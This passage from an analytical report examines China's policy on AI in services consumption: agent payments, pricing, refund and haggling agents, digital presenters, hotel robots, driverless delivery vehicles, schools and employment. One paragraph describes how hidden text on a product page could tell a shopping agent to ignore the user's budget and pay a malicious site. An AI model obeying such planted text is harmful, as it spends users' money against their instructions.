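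Sometimes even that first consent is doubtful. 贾天荣 reports that some users found AI payment switched on by default, that for others it came back on after they had turned it off, and that others lost important functions when they refused it.

In one case, an AI model called up the wrong payment code and a user lost 1,618 yuan. The agent had apparently interpreted the instruction correctly but had no reliable way to check who would receive the money. Under user agreements at Alipay and other platforms, an AI's actions on a user's behalf count as the user's own, and the user bears the risk.

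This wording matters because the E-Commerce Law requires a payment provider to cover losses from *unauthorised* payments unless it proves that the user was at fault. If everything an agent does counts as the user's own act, a mistaken payment looks authorised and the user may lose this protection. A court could reject such a clause, since China's Civil Code invalidates standard terms that unreasonably free a company from liability, but few people will go to court over 1,618 yuan.

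Criminals could also trick an agent into paying on a malicious site, according to 塚越 (2026) in *中国アリババでは1.4億人が体験､｢商品検討→勝手に買うAI｣進化の衝撃*. They might, for example, hide text in a product page that tells the agent to ignore the user's budget. A human shopper would not see the text, but the model would read it along with the product description.

### What the rules say about agents and prices

The Cyberspace Administration, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026, a month before the June document's date. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the aim as orderly growth. The guidelines cover security, technical standards and adoption by industry, according to Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026). They include 19 priority uses, according to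 a University of Hong Kong notice, *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026).

Like the June document, the guidelines are "implementation opinions", so they guide companies but give shoppers little basis for claiming a refund. The technical work may help shoppers more. The law firm Han Kun's *新法规目录* (2026) lists eight guidance documents on how agents connect with one another, which the standards authorities published on 22 May. If an agent from one company could easily buy from another company's shops, people would depend less on any one platform's ranking.

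The Ministry of Commerce text covers fraud and pricing in half a sentence in measure 17, where the eight bodies call for better protection of consumers' information and better control of algorithms and consumer fraud. They do not name a forbidden practice or say which agency should act.

The best-known pricing complaint in China is that platforms use customers' data to charge regular customers more than new ones. The Personal Information Protection Law already bans unreasonable price differences based on automated decisions, but violations are hard to prove because each customer sees only one price. In its July report, CAICT recommends regular audits of algorithms and a ban on algorithmic price discrimination, but it also welcomes AI models that offer each person a tailored "price plan". When one customer gets a tailored discount, everyone else pays a higher price, so regulators would have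 to decide which differences are unreasonable.

### Usage, refunds and haggling

Alipay had processed 300 million agent payments by 26 May, according to 贾天荣. Chinese payment companies handle more than a trillion online payments a year by the central bank's count, so agents made well under one in a thousand. 塚越 reports that 140 million people had tried AI shopping at Alibaba, a figure that presumably counts people who ordered once the same as those who order every week.

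In October Alibaba announced Qwen Go, an assistant for tasks such as flight-delay claims and shopping refunds (TechNode, *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping*, 2026). According to 新立场NewPosition, when one tester could not remember which flight had been delayed, the agent found the booking, tried the airline's phone line without success, switched to text chat, declined a voucher and obtained 70 yuan in cash. Another tester got 52 yuan back because a Taobao price had dropped.

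Few people would spend half an hour pursuing 52 yuan, so this service hardly existed before. It also has to work repeatedly. 新立场NewPosition cites τ-bench, a 2024 test of AI agents in simulated shops and airlines, which measures how often an agent succeeds at the same task several times in a row. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will complete eight attempts in a row only 43 percent of the time. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but companies still mostly publicise the money saved. Buyers would learn more from completion rates and how often a person had to step in.

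Shoppers are also using AI to haggle. One said that Qwen had negotiated 200 yuan off a purchase and obtained a free gift priced at 199 yuan, according to 南京晨报's *千问砍价”走红，不仅省下200元，还获赠199元礼品* (2026). A shop posted a notice asking customers to stop making AI bargain repeatedly with its staff. Haggling through software takes the customer almost no effort but takes up an employee's time. The obvious defence is for the shop to use an agent that haggles back. Haggling doesn't add to total spending, since the 200 yuan the shopper saves comes out of the shop's takings.

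### Digital presenters

In measure 10, the ministries also encourage "digital humans", computer-generated presenters that sell goods in live video. Live selling is a large business in China, and human presenters have to talk for hours, often at night. A digital human combines a moving likeness with a synthetic voice, and a language model writes its sales talk and answers viewers' questions. JD's version had served more than 70,000 merchants by July, according to *让AI帮我们买东西，靠不靠谱？* (2026), a magazine article by 霁语.

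Digital presenters fit Lin's argument well. A small shop that could never afford a human presenter at three in the morning can now use a digital one, which doesn't get tired or forget the price. In June 2025, digital copies of the entertainer Luo Yonghao and his co-host sold 55 million yuan of goods on Baidu's platform in just over six hours, CNBC reported. Viewers had come for Luo, though, and an anonymous face reading out a product page will not sell nearly as much.

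Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Viewers can learn from the label that a presenter is artificial, but not whether a claim about the product, such as a tea's health benefit, is made up.

### Hotels and restaurants

Measure 7 covers service robots, voice controls in hotel rooms, self check-in and automatic canteens. A typical hotel robot is a cabinet on wheels that saves employees the walk to a guest's room. An employee puts in an item such as a toothbrush, and the robot calls the lift by radio, rides up and telephones the guest from outside the door.

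Whether automating deliveries saves money depends on the size of the hotel. In a hypothetical example where each delivery takes a worker five minutes and labour costs 25 yuan an hour, a hotel with 40 deliveries a day would save 100 hours a month, worth 2,500 yuan. A hotel with eight a day would save 500 yuan. The small hotel's actual saving would be lower, because it still needs somebody at the desk all night, and that person may have nothing else to do. Automation therefore favours large hotels, which are usually already more standardised.

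Check-in for foreigners is a better example of what AI can do about uneven service. Hotels have to register foreign guests with the police, and a receptionist who rarely sees a foreign passport may take a long time or turn the guest away. The ministries specifically ask for machines that read passports from any country, which remove the problem for small hotels as well.

CAICT's examples from restaurants include a robot in Beijing's Chaoyang Park that makes and serves several kinds of coffee without help. CAICT considers this a step from novelty to reliable service, but gives no figures for sales or breakdowns. In Changsha, the tea chain 茶颜悦色 and the snack chain 鸣鸣很忙 use AI for management decisions and shop inspections. Customers don't notice this kind of automation, but it may well matter more, because ordering the right amount of milk, for example, saves money every day in every shop.

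### Driverless delivery vehicles

Driverless delivery is the most developed of the physical services in the 17 measures. The vehicles are small electric vans without a driver's cab. Most carry parcels along a fixed route between a courier depot and a neighbourhood pick-up station, so people still load the vans and take parcels the rest of the way to the door.

China had about 35,000 driverless delivery vehicles at the end of 2025 and 47,000 three months later, according to Yicai Global's *Price War Endangers Earnings at China’s Driverless Delivery Vehicle Makers*. By mid-2026 there were 55,000, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to Economic Daily's *无人配送车驶入规模化路口* (2026). Zelos, an affiliate of Alibaba, has just over half the market, and Neolix has 36 percent. The vehicles handle only 0.7 percent of express parcels.

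Yicai Global also cites a Caitong Securities forecast of more than 100,000 sales in 2026. The fleet grew by about 20,000 in the first half, so sales would have to be much faster in the second half to meet the forecast.

#### What a delivery costs

According to Economic Daily, a courier in one of China's largest cities costs 7,000 to 9,000 yuan a month, while a driverless delivery vehicle costs about 2,500. Vehicle prices are similar in small towns. In Juye county, Shandong, shops can buy a Neolix vehicle in 48 interest-free instalments of about 2,600 yuan, including maintenance and insurance, according to Qilu Evening News' *不光能送快递，县乡干洗店、回收站都用上了无人配送车* (2026).

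The cost per parcel depends almost entirely on how many parcels the vehicle carries. At one station in Hangzhou each vehicle moves at least 1,500 a day, according to China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (2026). Shenzhen had 837 vehicles in July (Xinhua's *Autonomous vehicles boost smart logistics in Shenzhen, China's Guangdong* (2026)), which together made 3.17 million deliveries that month, according to 张志峰 (2026), in *节约成本数百万，无人车带来的麻烦谁买单？*. Dividing these numbers gives:

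| | Hangzhou station | Shenzhen average |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels per vehicle per day | 1,500 | 122 |
| Vehicle cost per parcel, at 2,500 yuan a month | 0.06 yuan | 0.66 yuan |

Shenzhen's vehicles also covered only about eight kilometres a day each, so they stood idle most of the time. One remedy Yicai Global mentions is to carry JD's parcels by day and SF Express's by night.

The July deliveries saved Shenzhen's companies an estimated 3.1 million yuan, or about one yuan per parcel. If the companies passed all of this on to shoppers, a 100-yuan online order would become 1 percent cheaper, which few shoppers would notice. The saving matters to a courier company with thin margins, but it is unlikely to cause a boom in consumption.

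Makers of delivery vehicles may be cutting prices further than they can afford. New competitors have pushed some tender prices below 2,000 yuan a month, which is less than the vehicles cost to run. Customers gain for now, but prices will have to rise again unless costs fall.

The case for extra spending is more convincing in places like Juye, where dry cleaners and recycling stations also use the vehicles. A dry cleaner who can collect coats from the next town for 2,600 yuan a month may reach customers who had no dry cleaner before.

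#### Where the vehicles may drive

Measure 11 of the June document confines trials to areas such as industrial parks, schools and mountains, but by September more than 200 cities had opened some public roads to delivery vehicles, according to 张志峰.

A national standard from the public security ministry, GA/T 2388-2026, took effect on 1 July. According to 驿站's *全国首部无人车“交规”实施* (2026), the standard limits driverless delivery vehicles to 20 km/h on side roads and in cycle lanes and 30 km/h on main roads, and bans them from motorways, elevated roads and urban expressways. If something fails, a vehicle must give a warning within five seconds and stop safely at the roadside within ten. Companies have until August 2027 to make older vehicles comply.

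The standard is only recommended, so police can use it to judge a vehicle but not to fine anybody. In *无人配送车如何罚谁担责？*, 黄婉琼 (2026) describes a driverless delivery vehicle that police in Jiangxi stopped in May because it had a home-made number plate and had left its approved route. They impounded it and summoned the company, but could find no rule that clearly allowed a fine, as traffic law is written for drivers. If such a vehicle counts as a motor vehicle, it needs a licensed driver, and if it doesn't, compulsory motor insurance won't pay its victims. Each city still decides which roads to open to these vehicles.

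#### Accidents and traffic jams

Delivery vehicles in Shenzhen recorded 0.35 accidents per 10,000 kilometres in July, or about seven in the month. 张志峰 compares this with 1.5 to 2 for ordinary city cars, but the comparison is too favourable to the delivery vehicles. At the car rate, someone who drives 10,000 kilometres a year would have an accident or two every year, so the figure must include every scrape. Delivery vehicles also drive slowly on easy roads, as 张志峰 points out. With only seven accidents, chance alone could double or halve the next month's rate.

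In June, a driverless delivery vehicle in Qingdao ran into a Tesla, which hit the truck in front, and police held the operator fully responsible. The operator had 3 million yuan of insurance, of a type meant for closed sites like shopping centres, although the city requires 5 million yuan of special road cover. 孔德淇's commentary for Beijing Youth Daily, *无人车追尾事故敲响新业态治理警钟* (2026), blames the company for saving money on insurance and officials for checking only that the paperwork existed.

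Most complaints are about smaller problems. Shenzhen residents made 60 complaints in July, mainly about parking, since the vehicles have no legal parking spaces. A taxi driver in Henan told Dahe Daily that vehicles stop at junctions for over a minute while a queue forms behind them (*交警吐槽“它听不懂人话，根本不听指挥”*, 2026). They stop because they brake for anything within about 1.5 metres, and at rush hour there is always something that close.

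A police officer in the same province described a worse problem. When officers stopped traffic to let schoolchildren cross, a delivery vehicle detected a green light and kept driving forward. The police eventually moved the people aside and let it through.

Measure 15 could help with this. The ministries want cities to install roadside sensors, local computers and traffic management platforms for connected cars and delivery vehicles. Traffic lights could then transmit road closures to approaching vehicles by radio, and police officers could use a phone to stop a vehicle. But today's vehicles manage most journeys with their own cameras and maps. If their software can soon recognize an officer's raised hand and stop, cities will have paid for equipment they don't need. A cheap way for police to stop any vehicle remotely seems worth having in either case.

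### AI in schools

In measure 8, the ministries ask for AI models built for teaching, demonstration "smart classrooms", study assistants for pupils, assistants for teachers, and better teacher training. They also want new teaching methods in which people and AI share the work. The measure includes no test of whether pupils learn more, so a school could follow much of it just by buying equipment.

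The benefit will probably depend on how pupils use the assistants. Pupils still have to solve an equation if the assistant gives them a hint about the next step, but not if it gives them the full answer to copy. A teacher leading the lesson can notice the difference, so teacher training may matter more than the devices. If parents buy a study assistant for a child to use alone at home, nobody may notice whether the child is getting hints or copying answers.

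### Wages are also income

Lin treats labour as a cost that holds back consumption, but a courier's wage also pays for the courier's own shopping. Take a courier who earns 8,000 yuan a month and spends 80 percent of it, or 6,400 yuan. A vehicle costing 2,500 yuan replaces him, and his company splits the 5,500 yuan it saves equally between lower prices and profit. The other proportions are also invented:

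| Who gets the 8,000 yuan now | Amount | Share they spend | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, through lower prices | 2,750 | 70% | 1,925 |
| The company's owners | 2,750 | 20% | 550 |
| Vehicle makers and their staff | 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 |
| Total | 8,000 | | 3,725 |

Spending falls by 2,675 yuan if the courier stays unemployed. If he finds a job that pays more than about 3,300 yuan, spending rises, because the parcels still arrive and he also produces something else. So the claim about services depends heavily on what displaced workers do next.

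#### Couriers

About 60 percent of the 55,000 vehicles, or 33,000, replace human work on the last stretch of a delivery, and together they save more than 2 billion yuan a year in labour costs, by Economic Daily's rough estimate. That is about 5,000 yuan per vehicle per month, so the estimate seems to be based on each vehicle replacing about one courier.

The effect on couriers may be milder at the Foshan depot that China Daily visited. Couriers there used to take parcels to the pick-up station on three-wheelers. The new vehicle has cut the time this takes them by about 40 percent, and the manager wants them to use the saved time to collect parcels and deliver to people's doors. Couriers paid per parcel could gain if there are enough extra parcels. If there are not, the depot will eventually need fewer couriers.

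The effect so far is small. Even losing 33,000 jobs that pay 8,000 yuan a month would cut total wages by only about 3 billion yuan a year, less than 0.01% of retail sales. The concern is that the losses will grow. The China Federation of Logistics and Purchasing expects makers to sell 860,000 vehicles a year by 2030, and a 2023 trade union survey counted 84 million Chinese in platform and similar jobs, including couriers, food delivery riders and drivers.

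In *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* (Browning, 2026), Will Zhao of Neolix says that his business is about labour first and technology second. He was talking mainly about markets abroad, such as Europe and Japan, where companies cannot find enough drivers, so a vehicle that fills a vacancy does not replace a worker. This defence is weaker in China, where households already save partly because they fear losing work.

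#### Shop staff and customer service

AI software could affect customer service workers faster than driverless vehicles affect couriers, because a company can add a thousand AI agents overnight. The best evidence is an American study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It covered more than 5,000 customer service workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 percent, with the largest gains among the least experienced. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of complaints could manage with 13 percent fewer people. But that assistant only suggested answers to human workers, while current models can handle many conversations alone.

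*人工智能对服务业就业的影响机制* (黄一成, 2025) compared Chinese provinces from 2013 to 2022 and found a roughly U-shaped relationship between AI and service jobs, which fell at first and later grew. Workers with medium and high skills benefited, and modern services created more work than traditional ones. The findings are therefore somewhat reassuring for software designers, but less so for shop assistants. Because the data end before AI agents and delivery fleets had spread, the study can't show whether AI is now reducing or increasing service jobs in China.

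#### The official answer

The 17 measures do not mention jobs. The State Council's AI Plus programme did call for assessments of the risk to employment, more training in AI skills and support for innovation that creates work. In March, Justin Yifu Lin, an economist and prominent political adviser, responded to worries about employment by saying that AI will create new jobs, according to China Daily's *Justin Yifu Lin* (2026). He may be right over twenty years, but a 45-year-old courier who loses work to AI would need one of those jobs within a few months, in the same city and without a degree.

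Labour law gives workers some protection. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company dismissed a map data collector because AI now did his work. The tribunal and courts found the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not treat the change as an outside event that ended his contract. The ruling helps people with ordinary employment contracts, but many couriers and delivery riders work through contractors or platforms, which can simply send them fewer orders.
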